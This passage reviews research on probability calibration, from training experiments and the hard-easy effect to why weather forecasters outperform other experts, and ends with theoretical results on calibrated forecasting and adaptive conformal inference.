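*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) gives figures for 12 of the trainees. Their average calibration error, the second term in Murphy's formula, fell from 0.015 to 0.005. This means the typical gap between stated probability and the share of correct answers shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 7. Average overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0.

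An error of 0.005 is close to the lowest that a 200-question test can reliably detect. Even a perfectly calibrated person who uses the six probabilities 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% will have an expected calibration error, from chance alone, equal to the sum of p(1 − p) over those levels divided by 200. That is 0.95/200, or slightly under 0.005. The later sessions may have added so little because the trainees had little measurable error left to correct after the first feedback.

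Koriat and colleagues think the trainees learned to make simple adjustments to the probabilities they reported. The speed of the improvement is consistent with this, because one look at a calibration curve can show people that their probabilities are too high but can't teach them much about history or geography. Stone and Opel also note that the feedback had no effect on discrimination, which fits the same explanation.

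The training transferred modestly to several related tasks but not to two others, and the three-session experiment also found only limited transfer. Koriat and colleagues report that the improvement didn't carry over to tasks with the same answer format but different content. They conclude that a poor choice of numbers can't be the whole problem. If trainees had only needed to give a lower number for the same feeling of certainty, that adjustment should have helped with other subjects too. Babadimas and colleagues, who later tested transfer themselves, attribute the failures to trainees not seeing the connection between the new task and the old one. They also point out that the Adamses, who did find some transfer to an unfamiliar task, had trained people on several different tasks.

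Koriat and colleagues proposed that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. They had 68 people answer ten questions in the usual way and then ten more after listing reasons for and against each answer. Calibration error fell from 0.022 to 0.005 and overconfidence fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, although nobody received feedback. The share of correct answers also rose from 63% to 67%.

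In a second experiment with 200 people, calibration improved significantly among those who wrote down one reason why their chosen answer might be wrong, with the error falling from 0.015 to 0.009. It barely changed among those who wrote down a reason in favour. People found it hard to think of objections, and the researchers excluded 11 who had been asked for reasons against their answers but had mostly written reasons in favour. So a trainee who knows from a calibration curve that she is overconfident may still not know which of her answers to doubt.

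### Calibration researchers take the test

In their follow-up report, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared three groups on 500 general-knowledge questions. Fifteen people had taken part in the earlier training, some three to six months before and others a year before. Twelve had no training. The remaining eight were calibration researchers who had read the literature on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and two of their assistants. The questions asked which of two places had more people, which of two cities was farther from a third, or which of two historical events came first.

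Some of the trained people had seen the questions during their training, but without the answers.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |

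The trained group was significantly better calibrated than the researchers or the untrained group. The researchers were no better calibrated than the untrained group, but all eight of them were underconfident, while 11 of the 12 untrained people were overconfident.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff believed that the researchers had overcorrected for overconfidence. Nobody had tested the researchers before they began to study calibration, but the team's first calibration data offered a rough comparison. It came from 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, who were similar to the researchers but knew nothing about calibration, and who were severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff hoped that readers who knew about both overconfidence and overcorrection would do better, and offered to analyse the results of the first 40 who wrote in to try the test.

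Reading about other people's overconfidence had apparently changed the researchers' answers, though instructions usually have less effect. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the project's final report, describes an experiment in which participants received extensive instructions on what confidence judgments mean and how the calibration score works, but the instructions had no effect.

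### The hard-easy effect

When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff separated the hard questions from the easy ones, they found that practice with feedback had not removed the hard-easy effect. Despite its good score, the trained group was still overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist F. R. Clarke, five listeners identified words through noise and scored their own confidence ratings after each of 12 practice tests. They ended up well calibrated on average, but were still overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clearer ones.

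The effect arises because people's confidence changes less than their accuracy. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments and sub-experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Average confidence rose and fell very closely with accuracy, so people did notice when a test was harder, but they didn't lower their confidence enough.

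If researchers call a question hard because many participants got it wrong, they will include some questions on which people were merely unlucky. Bad luck lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, so those people will look overconfident even if they judged their chances correctly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore decided which questions were hard before looking at any answers. They divided the larger of the two numbers behind each question, such as the populations of two cities, by the smaller, and classed the 250 questions with the largest ratios as easy. Across all three groups, people answered 81% of the easy questions correctly and 58% of the hard ones.

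The researchers then calculated a sensitivity ratio for each person:

sensitivity = (average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard questions) / (share correct on easy questions − share correct on hard questions)

The ideal ratio is 1, meaning that confidence rises as much as accuracy. At 0, the person is equally confident on both sets. The untrained group averaged 0.37, the trained group 0.30 and the calibration researchers 0.60. When accuracy rises by 24 points, a person with a ratio of 0.30 becomes only about 7 points more confident.

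The training had not made people more sensitive to difficulty. The trained group's ratio was slightly lower than the untrained group's, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers' advantage was too large to be due to chance, and even the least sensitive of them did better than most people in the other two groups.

Anyone with a ratio below 1 will be overconfident on sufficiently hard tests and underconfident on sufficiently easy ones. In between is a level of difficulty at which the two errors cancel out. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this happened at about 78% correct for the untrained group, 63% for the trained group and 58% for the calibration researchers. If confidence rises in a straight line with accuracy, then

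overconfidence = (1 − s)(c − a)

where s is the sensitivity ratio, c is the share correct at which the errors cancel out, and a is the share correct on the test in question. A negative result means underconfidence. For the 500-question test, the formula gives +6 points for the untrained group, −3 for the trained group and −7 for the researchers, which matches what happened. It can also estimate how the groups would have done on other tests:

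| Share correct on the test | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +11 | +2 | −1 |
| 70% | +5 | −5 | −5 |
| 80% | −1 | −12 | −9 |

On a test hard enough that all three groups got only 60% right, the researchers' average overconfidence would have been closest to zero. On an easy test, the untrained group would have looked best and the trained group worst. These are rough estimates from small groups, and average overconfidence is only one part of calibration error. But they show how much the ranking of the three groups depends on the choice of questions.

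Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that perhaps the trained group were "just lucky", because the follow-up test was about as difficult as the end of their training. The group answered 67% of the questions correctly in the last round of training and 68% on the follow-up test. They had learned a level of confidence that suited questions of about that difficulty.

The training still helped. The untrained group also got 68% right, so the trained group's better calibration can't have come from finding the test easier. Months after training, the trained group still claimed certainty less often. But they hadn't learned when to raise or lower their confidence, and on much easier questions their new caution would have made them seriously underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues had anticipated this in 1976, when they suggested that trainees might need separate practice on hard and easy tasks for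 the training to generalise.

Perceptronics' final report gives a less favourable account of the calibration researchers. It describes them as no more sensitive to differences in their own knowledge than untrained people, but the original figures don't support this, since the researchers' average ratio was 0.60 and the untrained group's was 0.37. The report also describes the researchers' lower confidence as a mere "technical correction". This is more plausible, because lower confidence alone would account for most of the change from overconfidence to underconfidence.

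It may be hard to teach people to be more sensitive to how difficult a question is, because they have few clues beyond their own uncertainty. When participants gave an easy question a probability of 50%, meaning that they were guessing, they chose the right answer about 60% of the time. The calibration researchers did this too, and to them these questions felt like ones they couldn't answer.

Asking people to compare questions did not help either. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, had participants sort questions into piles by how much they knew about them and then state one probability for each pile. The results were indistinguishable from those of earlier experiments.

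Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that full sensitivity might take two steps. A person would first judge how sure she felt, then lower her confidence if the question seemed like the kind that people often get wrong. Both had above-average sensitivity, even among calibration researchers, but they had not consciously used this method and could not explain how they had done so well.

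## Why weather forecasters did better than other experts: the debate of 1977 to 1987

The training experiments showed that feedback can improve calibration, but not that it had made weather forecasters so well calibrated, because forecasters have other advantages over people answering quiz questions. They are experts in their subject, answer the same question thousands of times, and can look at a computed forecast before stating their own. Between 1977 and 1987 researchers argued over which of these advantages mattered, using comparisons with other experts and experiments in forecast offices.

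### Knowledge of the subject

At Denver, even the forecasters who were clearly overconfident in their temperature ranges did better than people in many earlier experiments. Murphy and Winkler attributed this to the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology, since most participants in the other experiments were not experts on the quantities they had to estimate.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported a more direct test of expertise in 1977. They gave graduate students in psychology questions about psychology and about general knowledge, and the students were no better calibrated on psychology. The students had much less experience than the Denver forecasters, but the result suggests that people can learn a subject without learning how much to trust their knowledge of it.

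Experienced professionals can be badly calibrated too. In a 1981 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead had physicians at an outpatient clinic estimate the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with coughs, and checked the estimates against chest X-rays. When the physicians put the chance at nearly 90%, fewer than one in five patients had pneumonia.

Part of the gap between physicians and forecasters may come from the rarity of pneumonia. Suppose that 3% of patients with coughs have it, and that a certain set of symptoms is ten times as common in those patients as in the others. A patient with these symptoms then has about a 24% chance of pneumonia. A physician who considers only the symptoms, as if half of patients with coughs had pneumonia, will say 91%.

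A forecaster who makes the same mistake about rain will be much less wrong. At Philadelphia it rained in about 18% of 12-hour periods. If a pattern on the weather map is ten times as common before rain as before dry weather, the chance of rain is about 69%. A forecast of 91% is therefore 22 points too high, compared with 67 points for the physician. Forecasters also have records showing how often it rains in each month, whereas a physician may have no such figure for the patients at a particular clinic.

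Frederick Sanders's forecasts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fit this explanation. Both students and instructors made them, and even the inexperienced forecasters did well, except on events that happened very rarely or nearly always. Good calibration on fairly common weather events therefore did not require decades of experience. A physician diagnosing pneumonia is judging a rare event, the kind that gave Sanders's forecasters trouble.

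Formal training in probability is an even less likely explanation. In *Probability Forecasts* (1975), Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters and found enough confusion about probability to recommend a training manual for every forecaster.

About half the forecasters said that their beliefs about how the public interpreted rain probabilities affected the forecasts they issued. Some moved their forecasts towards "rain" or "no rain", while others moved them towards the usual frequency of rain for the place and season. The first habit makes forecasts too extreme and the second makes them too cautious, so the two could partly cancel out in the national record and make individual forecasts look better calibrated than they were.

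### Practice with one question

The St. Louis experiment of 1972–73 is a better test of the effect of practice, because the same forecasters answered familiar and unfamiliar questions about the same weather. On each of 257 occasions, the forecaster on duty made several forecasts for each of three 12-hour periods. These were the usual rain probability, the probabilities of rain at five gauges and anywhere in the area, and the share of 20 gauges that would record rain.

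Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, found that the usual forecasts, the forecasts for single gauges and the estimates of coverage were all quite reliable, but that the probabilities of rain somewhere in the area were considerably too low on average. The forecasters had the same knowledge and weather maps for all four, so neither can explain why they did well on the first three and badly on the fourth.

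Unfamiliarity alone can't explain it either, because the coverage question was also new. In 93% of cases the forecasters answered it with the number they had just given as the usual rain probability, which is correct because the two quantities are equal. For rain somewhere in the area, they mostly repeated their highest gauge probability, which was often too low. Their practised judgment carried over to a new question only when the old number was also the right answer to the new one.

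Some of the forecasters may have confused the two kinds of probability. In the national survey, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain forecast, and 36% preferred to define it as the chance of rain somewhere in the area. But the St. Louis forecasters' usual forecasts would have been too high for a typical gauge if they had been estimating the chance of rain somewhere in the area, and they were not too high. Every response sheet also defined both probabilities. The forecasters had little chance to discover their mistake during the winter because the readings from the gauge network were not immediately available.

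### Bridge players and related events

In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren reported that expert bridge players were also very well calibrated. In bridge, two pairs of players first bid for a contract, which commits one pair to winning a certain number of tricks, and then play the hand. After the bidding, Keren asked players for the probability that the contract would succeed. The experts were close to perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident.

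Keren argued that forecasters and expert bridge players can learn from outcomes because the events they judge are related. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain ahead of a certain kind of front, and then sees dry weather, learns something useful for the next such front. A bridge player whose contract fails because the opponents' trumps divided badly will meet the same problem again. By contrast, learning that potatoes come from the Andes does not help someone with the next quiz question, which may be about the length of a river.

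This would explain why ordinary life doesn't make people well calibrated about general knowledge, even though they often find out they were wrong. It also fits the St. Louis results, since a forecaster can learn a lot about rain at one gauge without ever seeing how often at least one of twenty gauges records rain.

Some kinds of feedback can work even when the questions are unrelated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees improved on general-knowledge questions that had little to do with each other. They could apply what they learned from their calibration curves to the next question, whatever its subject. Keren's argument is therefore strongest for outcome feedback, where learners see one result at a time and have to find the pattern themselves. Even there, it applies only to how people learn in practice, because mathematicians have since shown that a forecasting rule can in theory become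 calibrated from outcomes alone, whether or not the events are related.

The amateurs also find out within minutes whether each contract succeeded, and their contracts are as closely related as the experts'. If prompt results on related events were enough for good calibration, amateurs who play regularly should become well calibrated too. They may need to play many more hands, or they may not study their results as carefully as experts do.

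Expert bridge players also know more about the odds. When the opponents hold five cards in a suit, the cards divide three and two about 68% of the time. A simple finesse, an attempt to win a trick with a card lower than one the opponents hold, works about half the time. A contract that needs both has roughly a 34% chance. An expert can work this out at the table, but an amateur who sees two reasonable chances may feel that the contract will probably succeed. Comparing experts with amateurs therefore can't separate the effect of feedback on the experts' calibration from the effect of knowing these figures.

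Later research on bridge shows that the benefit of feedback can be narrow. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their results before each session and received the results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they still predicted that they would do better than they did. Predicting one's own results may invite more wishful thinking than predicting rain, because weather forecasters can't influence the rain and it doesn't reflect on their ability.

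### The Zierikzee experiment

None of these comparisons followed the same forecasters before and after they received feedback. Harald Daan, a Dutch meteorologist, and Allan Murphy did so at Zierikzee, in the south-west of the Netherlands. From October 1980, forecasters there gave experimental probabilities for wind speed, visibility and rain in six-hour periods. Daan and Murphy examined the first year's forecasts and found that the probabilities were generally too high.

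They showed the forecasters these results, and the forecasters continued for a second year. *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compared the two years and found that the forecasts had become better calibrated and more skilful. In a field study of rainfall amounts in the United States, published in 1985, Murphy and other colleagues also found that calibration feedback helped.

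During the first year at Zierikzee, the forecasters worked with the weather every day and could see whether the wind rose or the fog came in, but their probabilities were still too high over the year as a whole. Practice and outcome feedback had not completely removed the error. It shrank after the forecasters received performance feedback.

But by the second year the forecasters also had a year's experience of stating probabilities for these events. They might have improved without the summary, especially if their forecasts were already getting better towards the end of the first year. Murphy and Daan's title names both feedback and experience, but researchers can't separate their effects by comparing one year with the next. They would have to withhold the summary from some forecasters, as Thomas and Sadacca did with a quarter of their Army trainees.

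A change in the weather can produce a similar improvement. Suppose the forecasters give strong winds an average probability of 20% in both years, but strong winds occur in 15% of periods in the first year and 20% in the second. The average forecast will be too high in the first year and correct in the second, even though the forecasters have learned nothing. A comparison group forecasting for the same place in the same year would rule out this explanation as well.

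Greater skill also does not prove that the forecasters had become better at telling windy periods from calm ones, because lowering probabilities that are too high is enough to improve the Brier score. A rise in resolution would be better evidence that they had learned something about the weather itself from experience.

American forecasters had some access to performance feedback long before the Dutch experiment. In 1967 Lawrence Hughes of the Weather Bureau's Central Region wrote a memorandum on using the region's verification printout to improve rain probabilities. The good national record therefore does not clearly show what people can learn from outcomes alone, since at least some of the forecasters could also study summaries of how their forecasts had turned out.

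### Computed guidance

Forecasters also have the advantage of statistical guidance, which turns the output of a computer model of the atmosphere into probabilities. The Weather Service's system in the early 1970s, PEATMOS, was based on records of what had happened after similar model output, such as how often it rained when the model predicted a relative humidity of 80%. A forecaster who copied good guidance would therefore be well calibrated without having learned anything from feedback.

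In the winter of 1972–73, Murphy and Winkler tested how much forecasters relied on the guidance. Nine forecasters at Great Falls, Montana, made forecasts for five places, and six at Seattle made forecasts for two. Each time, the forecaster studied all the information except the guidance, stated a probability of rain, looked at the guidance and then stated a final probability.

| | Great Falls | Seattle |
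|---|---|---|
| Average forecast before seeing the guidance | 20% | 35% |
| Average guidance forecast | 18% | 43% |
| Average forecast after seeing the guidance | 20% | 35% |
| How often it rained | 12% | 28% |

The guidance changed the forecasts very little. When it differed from a forecaster's first probability, the forecaster moved about a fifth of the way towards it on average. If a forecaster had said 30% and the guidance said 80%, a typical final forecast would be 40%. Because the forecasters mostly used steps of 10%, a smaller disagreement would often have led to no change.

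Their scores barely changed either. At Great Falls the guidance scored slightly better than the forecasters, and their final forecasts were slightly better than their first ones. At Seattle the guidance scored worse than the forecasters, and looking at it made their forecasts slightly worse.

The Seattle forecasters were right to be wary of the guidance, because when it gave a probability of 80% or more, it rained only 54% of the time. Their own forecasts were also too high, but would have been much worse calibrated if they had copied the guidance. Murphy and Winkler point out that hills and other local features strongly affect rain in both regions and that PEATMOS did not yet allow for them properly, so the guidance may have been more useful elsewhere.

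The order of the steps probably made the guidance look less influential than it was in daily work. By the time the forecasters saw it, they had studied everything else and committed to a number. Murphy and Winkler thought the guidance might have had more effect if the forecasters had seen it earlier. The experiment also did not test forecasting without tools, because the forecasters had all their other sources of information when they made their first forecast.

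The earlier record is stronger evidence that forecasters did not need computed probabilities, because the Philadelphia forecasters and Sanders's students and instructors did well years before PEATMOS.

By 1984 it had become harder to separate forecasters' skill from that of their tools. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the Weather Service was computing probability forecasts for many variables, and forecasters consulted them along with other information. Comparisons of the computed forecasts with the forecasters' own showed that the rain probabilities were reliable. But if a forecaster had read the computed probability first, some of that reliability might have come from it, and the published forecast did not show how much. Murphy and Winkler's method avoids this problem by recording a forecaster's probability both before and after the forecaster sees the computed one,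 but only for forecasters who take part.

### What the comparisons left unresolved

The table below compares the main groups. "Prompt results" means that people could soon find out what had happened in most of the cases they judged.

| Group | Same kind of judgment many times | Prompt results | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia forecasters, next day's rain | Yes | Yes | Good |
| St. Louis forecasters, rain somewhere in the area | No | No | Too low |
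| Expert bridge players | Yes | Yes | Very good |
| Amateur bridge players | Yes, but less often | Yes | Overconfident |
| Physicians, pneumonia | Yes | Often not, in ordinary practice | Far too high |
| Psychology students, their own subject | No | No | No better than on general knowledge |

Both well-calibrated groups had long practice with one kind of judgment and saw the results promptly. The amateur bridge players' results suggest that practice and prompt feedback do not always produce good calibration, at least when there is less practice. The best evidence that expertise is not enough either comes from the St. Louis forecasters, who did well on one question about rain and poorly on another.

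The table can't show whether practice or feedback improved calibration more, because experts who had one nearly always had the other. A forecaster who issues a thousand rain forecasts also sees a thousand outcomes. The physicians had plenty of practice but may have had less feedback, since in ordinary work they don't X-ray every patient with a cough, and a patient who recovers at home may never come back. But they also differ from forecasters in many other ways, including the rarity of the event, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of feedback.

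Researchers also could not tell how much forecasters had gained from seeing daily outcomes and how much from summaries of their record. The results from Zierikzee suggest that the summaries mattered, because the forecasters' probabilities were too high after a year of seeing outcomes. An office could have answered the question by giving calibration curves to a randomly chosen half of its forecasters and comparing the two halves' forecasts for the same days.

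## What outcome feedback can guarantee in theory, 1982 to 2026

While psychologists and meteorologists compared groups of people, statisticians asked what a forecaster could achieve in principle by learning from outcomes. The answer depends on whether the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, as weather forecasters usually do and people answering a list of quiz questions usually don't.

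### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered an ideal forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Each evening she states the chance of rain for the next day, knowing whether it rained on every earlier day. Dawid proved that she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run.

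Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Her error will be 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't, so by her own reckoning the expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. Past errors don't change this, because she took them into account when she chose 30%. She therefore expects her errors to cancel out over time. The average error over n days should typically be no more than 0.5/√n in either direction, which is five percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000.

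The argument also works for any subset of days, as long as she picks each day before she knows its outcome. She must be just as certain of her calibration on Mondays, on days after rain, and on days when she says "30%".

Her certainty may be misplaced, because the theorem describes her beliefs, not her record. One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, whatever happened the day before. If it has rained on r of the first n days, she gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next. Where it rains on 30% of days in the long run, her forecasts settle near 30% and she looks well calibrated. But if the chance of rain rises to 60% after a wet day, she will still forecast about 30% for the day after a wet one. In a published reply to Dawid, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave a more extreme case. A forecaster who is certain of rain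 on every odd-numbered day and dry weather on every even-numbered day is also coherent, though the weather would probably soon prove her wrong.

Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster has no reason to recalibrate because of her past record, even when doing so seems sensible. Suppose she says 30% again after it has rained on only 20% of her previous "30%" days. She already knew that record when she arrived at 30%, so if 30% was her coherent judgment given everything she knew, the record can't be a reason to change it to 20%. Dawid still thought that real forecasters should test their own beliefs as they would a statistical system, and revise or replace them when they fit the record poorly, even though this breaks the rules of coherence.

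The Dutch forecasters at Zierikzee had already seen a year of outcomes when Murphy and Daan showed them a summary, and their calibration then improved. An ideal forecaster would have learned nothing from the summary because she already knew every outcome in it. If the summary did help, it was because real forecasters don't keep a perfect tally of hundreds of forecasts in their heads.

### Without outcomes

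In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) considered a coherent person who regards a series of events as exchangeable, meaning that her probabilities would be the same if the events came in a different order. If she gets no feedback on the outcomes as she goes, she should expect to be calibrated on these events only if she also regards them as independent.

For example, a student answers 100 questions using what one teacher taught her. She thinks the teacher was equally likely to be good, which would make 90% of her answers right, or bad, which would make 50% right. She therefore gives each answer a 70% chance of being right. But she expects to get either about 90 or about 50 right, and is very unlikely to get 70. Either way, she will be miscalibrated by about 20 points even though her reasoning is correct.

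If she hears the correct answer after each question, she soon finds out which kind of teacher she had. After getting nine out of ten questions right, she should give an 89% probability that her next answer is right. She can expect to be calibrated only if she gets feedback, because it lets her change her probability as she learns.

Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", even though Lichtenstein had run one of the most successful training experiments with Fischhoff. Their trainees had answered 200 questions at a time without learning any of the answers. Dawid describes an argument by J. M. Harrison that a trainee can't simply treat general-knowledge questions as independent because their subjects are unrelated, since the same person answers them all. If she isn't sure how good her judgment is, each wrong answer gives her a reason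 to doubt her other answers.

Overconfidence is a fault despite this result. Kadane and Lichtenstein thought that the many findings of overconfidence were probably still valid, and students who are right only half the time when they say 90% should want to know that.

Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, developed the 1982 work into an objection to correcting all of a person's probabilities with one rule. Suppose the rule turns every 20% into 30%. If a forecaster divides tomorrow's possible temperatures into five ranges and gives each a 20% chance, the corrected probabilities add up to 150%. The only rule that always keeps the total at 100% is one that leaves every probability unchanged.

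The objection doesn't apply to a rule for only one kind of event. Someone who overforecasts rain can lower her 80% for rain to 70% and raise her 20% for dry weather to 30%, as long as she doesn't apply the same change to every other 80% and 20%. A correction can also help people whose probabilities were never coherent. But Kadane and Fischhoff warn that correcting probabilities may backfire if the new questions are easier or harder than the ones used to derive the rule. They recommend prompt, unambiguous feedback instead, so that people give better probabilities in the first place.

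### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid had wondered whether some coherent set of beliefs could be calibrated whatever the weather. Oakes (1985) proved in a one-page note, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, that none can. Anyone who knows a forecaster's rule can work out what she will forecast after any run of weather, and so describe a climate in which she is miscalibrated. In the simplest version, it rains whenever she gives a chance of rain below 50% and stays dry whenever she gives 50% or more, so every forecast is at least 50 percentage points from the outcome.

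Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but a guarantee for every possible sequence has to cover sequences that do. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, met this requirement by letting the forecaster choose her number partly at random. The imaginary opponent who controls the weather may know her method and all her past forecasts, but must choose rain or sunshine before she draws that day's number. If she picks 45% or 55% by tossing a coin, the opponent can no longer arrange for rain on exactly the "45%" days. With a suitable random method, the forecaster can make her calibration error as small as she likes on any sequence, given enough time.

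Journal editors found this hard to believe. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the first report and publication. Hart had meanwhile found a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker":

1. Suppose that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. She can work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest 10%.
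2. She then says "70%" only when the probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, luck will move the share of wet days by no more than about five points, so it will lie between 60% and 80%. Her error is at most ten points.
3. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy that she knows in advance. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, she must also have a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them, without knowing which one she faces.

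The last step is valid because the game has a finite number of moves and the players can randomise. In general, even if some strategy works against each opposing strategy, there may be no single strategy that works against them all.

Hart also shows that an expected error of at most 1/N is possible after N³ days. That means 1,000 days for an error of ten percentage points, 8,000 for five, and a million, or about 2,700 years, for one. The Philadelphia forecasters did far better in two years, with a typical gap of under two points on their next-day forecasts, but they faced ordinary weather rather than an opponent.

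The method requires no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that a calibration test can't distinguish a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather from one who knows its true probabilities. An examiner could make the test stricter by checking calibration separately on days after rain, or on days after two dry days, but for any list of such checks that a computer could carry out, some randomised method passes them all. They also describe a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of days and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it.

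An examiner can do better by comparing forecasters on the same days, and Foster and Vohra describe tests that can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one this way. An uninformed forecaster may also need an impractical amount of computation to pass a test.

Calibration alone was therefore never good evidence that weather forecasters understood the weather. Their resolution is better evidence, because it shows that the Philadelphia forecasters could tell many wet periods from dry ones in advance. The theorem also means that Keren's point about related events applies only to how people learn in practice.

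### Does the choice of score matter?

These guarantees use squared errors, as the Brier score does. Foster and Hart (2026) showed in *Proper Calibeating* that a method that guarantees calibration under the Brier score also guarantees it under every other bounded proper scoring rule, meaning one with a limit on the size of the penalty.

Calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. Suppose a farmer can cover his hay for $70 a day, and rain on uncovered hay costs him $100. He should cover it only if the chance of rain is above 70%. Forecaster C says 80% on 40 days, but it rains on only 24 of them, or 60%. If the farmer trusts C, he spends $2,800 on covers, while leaving the hay uncovered would have cost him $2,400. Economists call the $400 difference regret. Foster and Hart show that if forecasts are calibrated, the average regret from taking them at face value shrinks towards zero for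 every user with bounded gains and losses.

A related guarantee, from earlier work by Foster and Hart, does not carry over. They showed how to beat another forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's calibration error, which they called "calibeating". The simplest method keeps a running tally for each probability the other forecaster uses. Whenever C says 80%, the method forecasts the share of C's earlier "80%" days on which it rained. In the long run this lowers C's score from 0.166 to 0.15, the same as B's, without any knowledge of the weather beyond what C's forecasts contain.

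The same improvement may disappear under other scores. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them wet. One forecaster says 20% on five days, of which one is wet, and 80% on the other five, of which four are wet. A second says 0% on two dry days, 100% on two wet days and 50% on the remaining six, of which three are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the first is slightly better under another proper rule, the spherical score. So even when two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, which one is judged to discriminate better can depend on the score.

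### Ranges that widen after a miss

Conformal inference, a statistical method, offers a similar guarantee for ranges. It puts a range around any model's prediction and uses the model's past errors to set its width. A 90% range would have contained about 90% of earlier values. This works if new cases resemble old ones, but the ranges may be too narrow if conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every outcome. If α is the share of misses the user wants and αₜ is the setting used for day t, the rule is

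αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it caught it, and γ controls the size of the steps. A lower setting gives a wider range. With the values that Gibbs and Candès used, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel out one miss.

The setting can't drift away for ever. If it falls below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, which pushes the setting back up. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and must miss, which pushes it back down. Because the setting stays within these limits, hits and misses have to balance at close to nine to one. After T days,

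|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If the first setting is 0.1, the right-hand side equals 181/T. After 1,000 days the share of misses could still be as high as 28%, but after 10,000 it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%. This holds for any sequence of outcomes and any model. Unlike a single rain probability, a range can widen until it includes every possible value, so the method needs no randomness despite Oakes's result.

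Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, measured by the square of each day's price change. They examined 12 stocks and showed detailed results for four on which ranges with a fixed setting clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility fell outside the fixed ranges during the financial crisis of 2008. The adaptive ranges contained the volatility close to 90% of the time throughout, with no more variation than chance would produce.

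Those percentages are averages over two-year windows, so a bad month can go unnoticed. Starting from a setting of 0.1, the method could miss 23 days in a row before its range became infinitely wide. Over 10,000 days, those misses would add only 0.23 percentage points to the average miss rate. An investor might be ruined during those 23 days, and a single miss might cause an accident if a robot's monitor uses a conformal threshold.

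*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. A follow-up to the original method, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods without requiring the user to know the size of the shift. The follow-up still can't guarantee that today's range will contain today's value.

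### When outcomes come late or stop

A forecaster who predicts the temperature ten days ahead issues nine more forecasts before she can check the first. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with this delay the adaptive method behaves like ten separate copies, each of which learns from every tenth day. With the same settings as before, the bound grows from 181/T to 1,810/T, so it takes 100,000 days instead of 10,000 to guarantee an average within 1.8 points of the target. The method can also overcorrect, because it issues several more predictions before the effect of a change is visible (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, 2026).

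How much a delay matters in practice depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt point out that ten steps may be a long delay if patterns in the errors fade within a few observations, but a short one if they last much longer. In their simulations, when each error tended to resemble the one before, the ratio of the delay to the lifetime of the patterns strongly predicted how well the ranges performed. It predicted performance less well when only the typical size of the errors persisted, or when conditions switched at random between regimes.

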